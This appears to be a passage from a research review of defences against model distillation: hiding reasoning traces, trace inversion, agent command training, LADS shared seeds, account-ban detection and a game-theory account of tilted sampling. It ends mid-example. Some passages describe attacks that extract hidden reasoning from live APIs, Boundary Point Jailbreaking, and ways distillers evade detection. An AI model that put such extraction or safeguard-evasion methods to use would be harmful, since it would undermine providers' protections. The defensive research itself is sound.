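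The teacher's fall from 78.4% to 12.6% is also puzzling, because Jiang describes the defence as deleting the working from a finished reply, which should leave the answer unchanged. Jiang interprets the fall as the harm to customers who need the reasoning, but MATH-500 scores only the final answer. The defence must therefore often have lost the correct answer or left it in a form that the scoring program couldn't recognise. If it did the same to the training data, the student learned from many wrong or missing answers, and its fall to 31.4% overstates the effect of withholding the working alone.

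Some of the fall in performance is probably real. Students that Ma and colleagues trained on bare answers also got much worse at mathematics, and Jiang's explanation is that such students learn to skip the intermediate steps. A distiller who noticed this would leave the bare-answer examples out.

Code is different because the program itself shows how to solve the problem. Jiang's defence removed explanations and comments but left the function, which a provider can hardly withhold because it is what the customer asked for.

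Jiang tested only a naive attacker, who asks each question once and trains on every reply unchanged. The student model came from the teacher's own model family. A defence that fails against this attacker should also fail against a more careful one using the same student. The altered replies might be harder for students from other families to learn from.

### Writing a new trace from the answer

A distiller who lacks the trace can try to write one. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do this and called the method trace inversion. The attacker needs a second reasoning model with open traces, the surrogate, which may be much weaker than the protected model. The attacker collects the surrogate's traces $t$ and answers $y$ for a set of questions $x$, and has an ordinary language model condense each trace into a summary $b$. An inversion model then learns to go the other way, from the summary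 back to the trace, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t \mid x, y, b)\big]$$

The inversion model trains with the usual fine-tuning loss to imitate the surrogate's traces. It then takes the protected model's answers and summaries and writes a plausible trace for each answer, and the student trains on those traces. Another version uses only the answers, without the summaries.

The first test used DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces were available for comparison. The surrogate was a version of R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the inversion model was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. R1's traces averaged about 6,130 tokens. The reconstructions from summaries averaged about 4,970, while the same Qwen model without fine-tuning wrote only about 980. On a 100-point measure of how many tokens two texts share, the reconstructions scored 53 and the attempts by the model without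 fine-tuning scored 35. Two solutions to the same problem will share many words anyway, so a better test is what a student model learns from the reconstructions.

The student models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each training set covered 10,000 questions. JEEBench tests physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Accuracies are in %.

| Training data | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
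|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 | 22.9 | 9.1 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 8.8 |
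| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

The Qwen student's JEEBench scores are the most informative because training on R1's real traces raised them by 15.4 points, a gain that withholding the traces could prevent. Training on answers, with or without summaries, lowered the student's score. Training on traces rebuilt from summaries raised it by 8.0 points, about half the gain from the real traces. Traces rebuilt without the summaries raised it by only 1.4 points.

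With this surrogate, inversion without summaries left the students below their undistilled scores in four of the six columns, although Zhang and colleagues call it "still effective". Hiding the summaries too would have removed nearly all the benefit for a distiller with only a weak open model to learn from.

When R1 itself served as the surrogate, students trained on rebuilt traces sometimes did better than those trained on real ones. Llama scored 62.0% on MATH-500 with rebuilt traces and 59.6% with real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the inversion model, which already has the answer, leaves out R1's backtracking and dead ends. That would count against the assumption behind PART and TARS that a student needs such passages. But the difference is only 12 problems out of 500, and a rebuilt trace printed in the paper still contains "Hmm" and "Wait, let me check".

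### The test on a commercial model

Zhang and colleagues then used the method on GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces they could not see. Collecting 10,000 answers with summaries cost about $173. With the weak surrogate, the Qwen student scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% for a student trained on the surrogate's own traces. The researchers present this as evidence that hiding the trace does not prevent the theft of reasoning skill.

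The evidence is weaker once the students' scores before distillation are included. Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench before distillation, so it gained 3.3 points. It also gained 2.0 points on MATH-500 and lost 3.3 on LiveCodeBench. Llama gained 6.2 points on MATH-500, barely changed on JEEBench and lost 2.9 on LiveCodeBench.

Qwen did much better with R1 as the surrogate, scoring 76.0% on MATH-500 and 43.7% on JEEBench. But a student trained directly on R1's traces, without GPT-5.4 mini, scored 72.2% and 43.7%. R1's own traces matched or beat the rebuilt ones in four of the six combinations of student and test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. They expect inversion to help most when the protected model is much stronger than any surrogate the attacker has. Providers worry most about this case, and the closest evidence on it is the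 small gains with the weak surrogate.

With R1 as the surrogate, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH-500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. A distiller could afford far more than 15,000 queries. But some of the improvement may have come from training on more problems rather than from anything particular to GPT-5.4 mini. Many problems of this kind have published answers, and an inversion model could write traces from those too.

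When Qwen was trained directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, its accuracy fell to 19.8% on MATH-500, 1.6% on JEEBench and zero on LiveCodeBench. It may have learned from the summaries to describe a plan instead of carrying it out. The summary of the vector problem, for example, lists the steps of computing each expression, setting up a proportion and solving it, but contains none of the working. Training on the answers alone also lowered Qwen's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, from 28.9% to 0.8%, which looks more like a change in the format of its replies than a loss of skill. Because these students perform so poorly, a method can outperform them without extracting much from the protected model.

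For some programming tasks, training on answers alone worked better than training on rebuilt reasoning traces. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on answers alone for the programming questions and on rebuilt traces for the rest, its HumanEval+ score rose from 20.7% to 51.2%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are longer, fell from 10.0% to 5.3%.

### Agents have to show their actions

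An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, giving a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The provider can hide the reasoning between commands, but it can't hide the commands, because the customer's software has to run them. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested how much a student learns from the commands.

The student models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, could already reason well about single questions but were poor agents. For each of the teacher's steps, training left the reasoning section empty and taught the students only the command that followed. At test time, the students wrote their own reasoning in that section before acting.

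Training on thousands of commands could also damage skills that the student already had. To limit this, 15% of the samples in each update were texts that the student had written earlier, on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and general conversation. The loss was

$$\text{loss} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{commands}}\big[-\log p(y \mid h;\, \theta_S)\big] \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{old texts}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h;\, \theta_S)\big)\big]$$

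The first average is over the tokens in the teacher's commands, where $y$ is the correct token, $h$ is the text before it and $\theta_S$ are the student's weights. The second is over the tokens in the student's old texts, and it penalises the student for moving away from its original predictions, $p_0$. After training on commands, the smaller student's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell only from 74.7% to 71.7%.

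In another version, the student also learned to write a short summary of the teacher's reasoning just before each command. Kopiczko and colleagues call this summary a CoT-proxy. One teacher, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, condensed its own reasoning into at most two sentences per step. For the other teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers used the API's summaries unchanged.

AppWorld has 168 tasks in everyday applications, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software faults to fix. Success rates are in %.

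| Teacher | Student | Test | Before training | Commands | Commands and summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4B | AppWorld | 7.3 | 17.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
| | 4B | SWE-bench | 2.7 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| | 32B | AppWorld | 11.5 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| | 32B | SWE-bench | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4B | AppWorld | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | – |
| | 4B | SWE-bench | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | – |
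| | 32B | AppWorld | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | – |
| | 32B | SWE-bench | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | – |

Every student did better than before training, so these results are much stronger evidence against relying on hidden traces than the mathematics results. The AppWorld students of GPT-5.6 Luna learned from just 270 recorded runs on 90 tasks. The teacher succeeded on 89.3% of the test tasks, so a student with 4 billion parameters got more than halfway to its success rate without seeing any of its full reasoning. The SWE-bench students of GPT-5.6 Luna had more data, 2,970 successful runs, and each student's score comes from a single training run.

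On AppWorld, both students learned more from GPT-5.6 Luna's commands alone than from Qwen3.6-27B's full traces, given the same number of runs on the same tasks. A distiller may therefore prefer a strong teacher with hidden reasoning to a weaker one that shows its full traces.

With the open teacher, students trained on summaries also did at least as well as students trained on full traces. For the two larger students, the difference was too small to tell which worked better, but the smaller student's SWE-bench score was almost four times as high with summaries. One possible reason is that a student trained on full traces reasons at greater length and runs out of tokens. On AppWorld, the smaller student used up its token budget in about 20% of runs after training on full traces and in about 3% after training on summaries. But on SWE-bench it ran out more often after training on summaries,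 so this can't be the whole explanation.

Summaries helped these students but badly hurt those of Zhang and colleagues. The summaries came from different models, but the difference in training probably matters more. Here the summary supplemented the student's own reasoning, while in the earlier experiment the student learned to write the summary instead of reasoning. These students could also reason before they were trained on the teacher's outputs. Withholding the trace is most useful against a student that lacks this skill, and much less useful against one that reasons well and mainly needs to learn which command to give next.

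If OpenAI had withheld the summaries as well, student models trained on GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost 7 to 15 points but kept roughly 60% to 75% of their gains. OpenAI's customers would have had no explanation of the agent's actions.

### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

Outside researchers cannot compare a closed model's summaries with its exact traces, but OpenAI made this comparison in its internal study of cyber skills. OKDiario reported that the training tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity.

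Press accounts differ on how much of the advantage of exact traces remained after reinforcement learning. Asianet Newsable wrote that the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, when the student could use more computing power to answer. OKDiario wrote that it held only at the largest budget tested and reversed at smaller ones, which is a weaker case for hiding traces. Neither gives scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

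The pattern is plausible because a student model that has learned to reason at length needs enough computing power to do so. According to OKDiario, OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. This may hold for an attacker who can pay for a lot of computation, but one with less would have done better training on the output that every customer can see than on the traces.

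### Keeping the trace hidden

Withholding the trace also fails if someone can get it anyway. Outside researchers and distillers recovered hidden traces from live services at times in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their APIs to block the methods researchers had reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes one large attempt that began by early July.

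OpenAI has since measured its defences with automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, OKDiario reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The newer model is trained to refuse such requests, and separate classifiers check inputs and outputs. Because the model and the safeguards changed together, the figures do not show how much each contributed.

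If these averages held for every attempt, a distiller would need about 500 attempts, up from two, to recover one trace from an earlier prompt. That makes large-scale collection far more expensive and easier to notice, at least until someone finds a kind of attack that OpenAI's test did not include.

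## Can a defence act across many queries and accounts instead of on each answer?

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence acting on one reply at a time will probably fail. In their example, a mathematician who asks a model to prove a theorem may send exactly the same request as a distiller collecting proofs, so leaving out steps of the proof would harm both.

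A provider can learn more from a large set of related requests than from a single one. Anthropic looks for repeated variations of one prompt, huge volumes of requests on a few subjects, and content that a developer would want for training. Combining evidence from many requests also reduces false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 99 from distillers and 999 from ordinary customers. If the provider can link the 99 to one another, it has much better grounds for acting on them.

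### Giving different accounts the same random numbers

Lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS) works across accounts without identifying the distiller at all. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, leave the model's probabilities alone and control only the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. These come from a generator that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. When account $u$ sends a prompt $q$, the provider computes

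$$i = h(q), \qquad a_u[i] \leftarrow a_u[i] + 1, \qquad s = \mathrm{SG}(i,\, a_u[i]), \qquad x = G(q,\, \epsilon_s)$$

The private function $h$ sorts prompts into buckets by meaning, and $a_u[i]$ counts the account's prompts in bucket $i$. The function $\mathrm{SG}$ gives each combination of bucket and count its own seed $s$. The unaltered model $G$ then generates the reply $x$ using the random numbers $\epsilon_s$ from that seed.

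Suppose ten new accounts each ask the earlier question about the garden in the same words. Normally, the distiller would get ten independently written solutions. Under LADS, all ten accounts have a count of 1 in the same bucket, so they share a seed and the distiller gets the same solution ten times. If each account asks three times, the distiller gets three separate solutions instead of thirty.

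The same thing happens at each token. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software can draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick A if the number is below 0.67, B if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and C if it is higher. If the shared number is 0.80, all ten accounts get B. But a customer with one account can't predict the number, and would still get B in 24% of draws.

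The method is lossless only within a single account. Each reply is as probable as before, and repeated questions still get independent replies because the count changes the seed each time. But two people with separate accounts might get identical answers to the same question. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who evaluate a model from many accounts would see less variety, and suggest giving them access without shared seeds.

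### What the theory assumes

A student that trains on less varied data should do worse on new data. Diao and colleagues begin with a simplified case that has no prompts, where the seed depends only on how often an account has used the model. For a student with weights $\theta$ and $n$ independent training examples, a standard result limits the gap between the average training loss $L(\theta)$ and the expected loss on new data $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

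$$\sup_{\theta}\,|L(\theta) - \mathcal{E}(\theta)| \;\le\; 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well this kind of student could fit pure noise. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $K$ accounts send $T$ requests each, $n$ is $KT$ with ordinary sampling but only $T$ with shared seeds. For ten accounts with 100 requests each, shared seeds reduce $n$ from 1,000 to 100, which makes the limit about 3.2 times as large.

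When the analysis includes prompts, $n$ becomes $NT$, where $N$ is the number of buckets that the distiller's prompts fall into, and the limit gains extra terms that depend on how much the prompts within a bucket differ. The theorem therefore predicts substantial harm only if $N$ is far smaller than the distiller's number of accounts.

It also assumes that a small change in the prompt, with the same random numbers, changes the reply only slightly, which is doubtful for text. If a rewording raises A's probability from 0.67 to 0.82, the shared random number 0.80 now gives A instead of B, and the rest of the reply may then differ as well.

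### How much LADS reduced the benefit of distillation

The language tests used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the teacher, with its reasoning mode switched off. This model is far larger than those used in most of this research. It wrote nine rewordings of each training problem and answered all ten versions. Versions in the same bucket shared a seed with a probability of 0.7, to imitate imperfect sorting. HumanEval tests programming, and accuracies are percentages.

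| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59 | 73.39 | 62.72 |
| | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70 | 73.16 | 60.13 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54 | 28.18 | 22.47 |
| | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20 | 32.66 | 27.57 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70 | 71.95 | 65.20 |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of their gains, so distillation was still well worth doing. The comparison also lacks a student trained on one answer per problem. If that student did as well as the ones under LADS, the defence would have removed only the benefit of asking about the same problem repeatedly.

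In a test with image generators, 50 simulated accounts requested a million pictures. The quality measure was FID, which is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones more closely. With a large teacher, the student's FID was 8.50 under ordinary sampling with no defence. It rose to 29.8 when the accounts shared all their random noise and the provider sorted every request correctly, but only to 9.20 when they shared 70% of the noise and the provider sorted 70% of requests correctly.

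A distiller could respond by sending similar prompts from one account, or by rewording them so that they fall into different buckets. Diao and colleagues mention both but tested neither, and they consider it very hard to work out the private buckets. The distiller may not need to know the buckets, though. The mathematics tests used 7,500 of them, about one per training problem. A distiller with ten accounts could give each account a tenth of the problems and have it ask all ten versions of each. The counts for a problem would then run from 1 to 10, every version would get its own seed, and no account would send more requests than before.

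A provider might notice an account that sends every question ten times, so LADS could still be useful alongside detection. But shared seeds do little against a distiller who asks each question once and uses the other requests for new questions.

### What providers say they have detected

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It had connected accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, among other signs, and matched the metadata of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further activity by seven Chinese laboratories. The two reports give these totals:

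| Reported | Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million |
| | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
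| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The periods differ too much to allow a ranking, and not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean data it had already collected.

The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI, which tried to extract hidden reasoning, was much smaller. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and had stopped it by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many of the attempts succeeded.

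Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI said in November it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a pace that had risen sharply over the summer. OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts so that distillers get less data, more slowly and at greater cost, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The number of banned accounts does not show how much data the distillers already had.

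These campaigns would look very different from each other to a provider that checked one account at a time. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which an ordinary usage limit might catch. OpenAI's figures for 24 and 25 July come to about four suspicious requests per user, which a provider would recognise as a campaign only by comparing accounts.

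### Denials and disputed evidence

Outsiders can't check most of these claims. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity was related. OKDiario reported that in November OpenAI also attributed some attempts to DeepSeek.

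Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said similar allegations by the US government had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered Anthropic's accusation in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September. Javaheri and colleagues write that allegations against DeepSeek from early 2025 were rebutted before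 similar ones resurfaced.

### Why detection often comes too late

Anthropic's figures suggest that finding a campaign doesn't end it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the company sent two senators a letter dated 10 June that accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September total for May to July was 151 million, so at least 120 million exchanges must have come after 5 June or been missed in the first count.

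Just Security reports that distillers replaced banned accounts within hours. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, possibly because several companies use the same resellers. One reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Stricter identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive, but Toner warned the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

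Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, which is between five and six per account per day on average. Because the questions came from real people with varied purposes, they would look like ordinary use and lack the repetitive prompts that usually reveal a distiller. LADS would also do little to stop this, because such customers seldom ask the same thing.

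A distiller can also avoid the provider by buying conversation logs. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. SenseTime didn't need a Claude account for this, so Anthropic had none to ban. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, apparently to collect such logs.

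A distiller may need so little data that it can collect enough before the provider reacts. Kopiczko and colleagues greatly improved small students on a narrow set of tasks with 270 recorded runs. Copying a frontier model broadly would surely take more, but a provider that needs weeks to recognise a campaign will probably be too late to protect a narrow skill.

### The case for defences in real time

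Javaheri and colleagues call for "batch-level" defences, which judge a set of related requests together and act while the distiller is still collecting data. They believe that existing ones mostly detect campaigns in hindsight. They base their argument partly on experiments with further training and partly on the range of attacks that such defences could cover. For example, a distiller may use a closed model only to grade a student model's answers, which leaves no reasoning trace to protect. Another attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, automatically sends many queries to find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. In both cases, the pattern across requests may reveal more than any one reply.

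They criticise defences that act on single replies, but exempt filters for particular subjects. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to collect cybersecurity answers from Anthropic's Fable model because of such a filter, and switched to models that Zhipu considered less protected. A provider can accept wrongly refusing some requests in a dangerous field, but could hardly accept this across all of mathematics and programming.

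Javaheri and colleagues leave the development of a batch-level method to future work. The main difficulty is recognising related requests from different accounts and places within minutes or hours. LADS acts in real time, but only by making repeated questions less useful. Anthropic comes closer to what Javaheri and colleagues want when it blocks requests and bans the accounts behind them once it is confident that they belong to a campaign. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, though the campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic does not say how much data distillers typically collect before it acts, or how many genuine customers it blocks by mistake.

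According to eSecurity Planet, US security agencies recommend that providers change their responses when they suspect malicious distillation. This would combine detection with the kind of altered answers Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested. The agencies also want providers to share intelligence, because a campaign spread across several companies may look small to each of them. Music Business Worldwide reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. But Anthropic believes antitrust rules limit what the companies can tell one another, and has asked Congress to make sharing easier.

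## What are the best moves for a teacher and a student who respond to each other?

Researchers have tested most of the defences described so far against a passive student, which trains on every reply and weights them all equally. A real distiller can make the student adaptive by looking at the replies first and training mainly on the useful ones. A provider that expects this may choose a different defence, and the distiller may then change which replies it selects. Allouah and colleagues treat this exchange as a game and work out each side's best move.

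### The distillation game

The game has three probability distributions over the texts $y$ that might answer a prompt $x$. The reference teacher, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model without a defence. The released teacher, $\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}$, is the defended model that customers and distillers use. The effective training distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}$, is the mixture of texts that the student trains on after its developer has selected or weighted them.

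Every text also has a learning value $v(x,y)$, a number that is high if training on the text would make the student better at the target task. The teacher wants the average value of the training data to be low, and the student wants it to be high:

$$\min_{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Without limits, the teacher could release nonsense and the student could train on whatever it liked. Two budgets prevent this:

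$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{rel}})\big]\le\rho$$

The teacher's budget $\varepsilon$ represents the customers' interest in getting the model they pay for. The student's budget $\rho$ sets how selective the student can be, and a student with $\rho = 0$ is passive. However large $\rho$ is, the student cannot give weight to a text that the teacher never releases, because the divergence would be infinite. The student can filter and reweight traces, but it can't rewrite them or ask for more.

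The teacher's budget limits its KL divergence from the original model. That divergence rises a lot when the teacher starts writing things that the original model would hardly ever write, but fairly little when it stops writing things that it often wrote. Dropping a trace that the teacher would have written a third of the time adds 0.41 to the divergence, however much a customer would have liked the trace. KL divergence is therefore a rough stand-in for usefulness.

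### Each side's best response

Allouah and colleagues prove that both best responses have the same form:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\star}\propto e^{\eta v}\,\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}$$

for the student, and

$$\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}^{\star}\propto e^{-\lambda v}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

for the teacher.

This is an exponential tilt. The student multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that grows with the text's learning value, and the teacher multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as that value rises. Larger budgets allow larger tilt strengths $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

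The proof for the student replaces the fixed budget with a price of $1/\eta$ per unit of KL divergence. Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}$ over all texts. For one prompt and any training distribution $\pi$, rearranging the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v]-\tfrac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{rel}})=\tfrac{1}{\eta}\log Z-\tfrac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\star})$$

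The left side is the student's average value minus a weighted penalty for its selectivity. On the right, the first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ is the tilt. The tilt is therefore the best choice for that weight. The student's problem is convex, so some weight makes the tilt use exactly the whole budget. If the budget is too large to use up, the student trains only on the texts with the highest value. The teacher's proof is the same with the signs reversed.

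Suppose a prompt has three equally likely traces with learning values of 2, 0 and −1. With strengths of 1, the tilts are:

| Trace | Learning value | Original probability | Student's tilt | Teacher's tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| C | −1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Mean value | | 0.33 | 1.65 | −0.64 |
| KL divergence from original | | 0 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

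The student's tilt has a mean value of 1.65 and a divergence of 0.57, and subtracting the second from the first gives a score of about 1.07. Equal weights score 0.33. Training on trace A alone has a higher mean value, 2, but a divergence of 1.10, so it scores 0.90.

If the teacher tilts first and the student then tilts the released traces with the same strength, the factors $e^{-v}$ and $e^{v}$ cancel. The student then has equal weights and a mean of 0.33, the same as with no defence.

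### What it takes to cancel a defence

To undo the teacher's tilt, the student must tilt with equal strength, but this takes a budget of 0.58, while the teacher used only 0.38. With a budget of 0.38, the student could tilt only at a strength of about 0.86 and would reach a mean of 0.12, compared with 1.43 without the defence. Even if an adaptive student cancels the tilt completely, it only does as well as a passive student would with an undefended teacher, so the defence still leaves it worse off.

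The cancellation also assumes that both sides use the same learning values. If this student's true values were −1, 0 and 2, the reverse of the order the teacher assumed, the teacher's tilt would raise a passive student's mean learning value from 0.33 to 1.38. The distiller has the advantage here because it knows which model it is training and can test it on the target task, while the provider relies on a proxy.

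The distiller also needs enough samples of every trace. Under the teacher's tilt, trace A appears only three or four times in 100 replies, and the student has to weight those few very heavily. After reweighting, the 100 replies are equivalent to only about 27 equally weighted ones.

The shortage becomes much worse with long texts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence. If the original and released teachers differed by 0.05 per token, the divergence over a 400-token trace would be 20, and the number of samples needed would be on the order of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. No distiller could recover the original distribution over whole texts this way, but it doesn't have to, because a student can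 gain a lot just by giving more weight to the better traces it already has.

### How the game leads to antidistillation sampling

The theorem works for any learning value, so choosing one produces a defence. A natural choice measures whether a small training step on a text would lower the student's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the target task:

$$v_{\mathrm{grad}}(x,y)=-\big\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\;\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}(y\mid x;\theta)\big\rangle$$

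Here $\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}$ is the student model, or in practice a proxy for it, and $\theta$ denotes its weights. The learning value is the inner product from ADS with a minus sign, because it measures benefit rather than harm. The two minus signs cancel in the teacher's tilt, which therefore weights texts in proportion to $e^{\lambda\langle\nabla\mathcal{L},\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}\rangle}$. A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the exponent is the sum of the ADS penalties along the text, although Savani and colleagues derived their rule without modelling a game.

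### Product-of-Experts

Gradients are expensive to use while a model is writing, even with the shortcut in ADS that needs two runs of a proxy per token. Allouah and colleagues therefore also try a cheaper learning value, the gap between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the proxy give to a text:

$$v_{\mathrm{gap}}(x,y)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}(y\mid x)$$

The gap is large when the teacher would readily write something that the proxy would not, which may be a sign of a skill the proxy lacks. The teacher's tilt becomes

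$$\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}^{\star}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}^{\,\lambda}$$

This is a geometric mixture of the two models. Allouah and colleagues call the defence Product-of-Experts (PoE), after Geoffrey Hinton's method of combining models by multiplying their probabilities. They write the weight as $\gamma$ and keep it between 0 and 1. To generate each token, the software does the following:

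1. It runs the teacher and the proxy on the text so far, which gives each model's log-probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It adds $(1-\gamma)$ times the teacher's log-probabilities to $\gamma$ times the proxy's, and divides by the temperature.
3. It turns the results into probabilities with the softmax, draws a token and adds it to the text.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and the temperature is 1:

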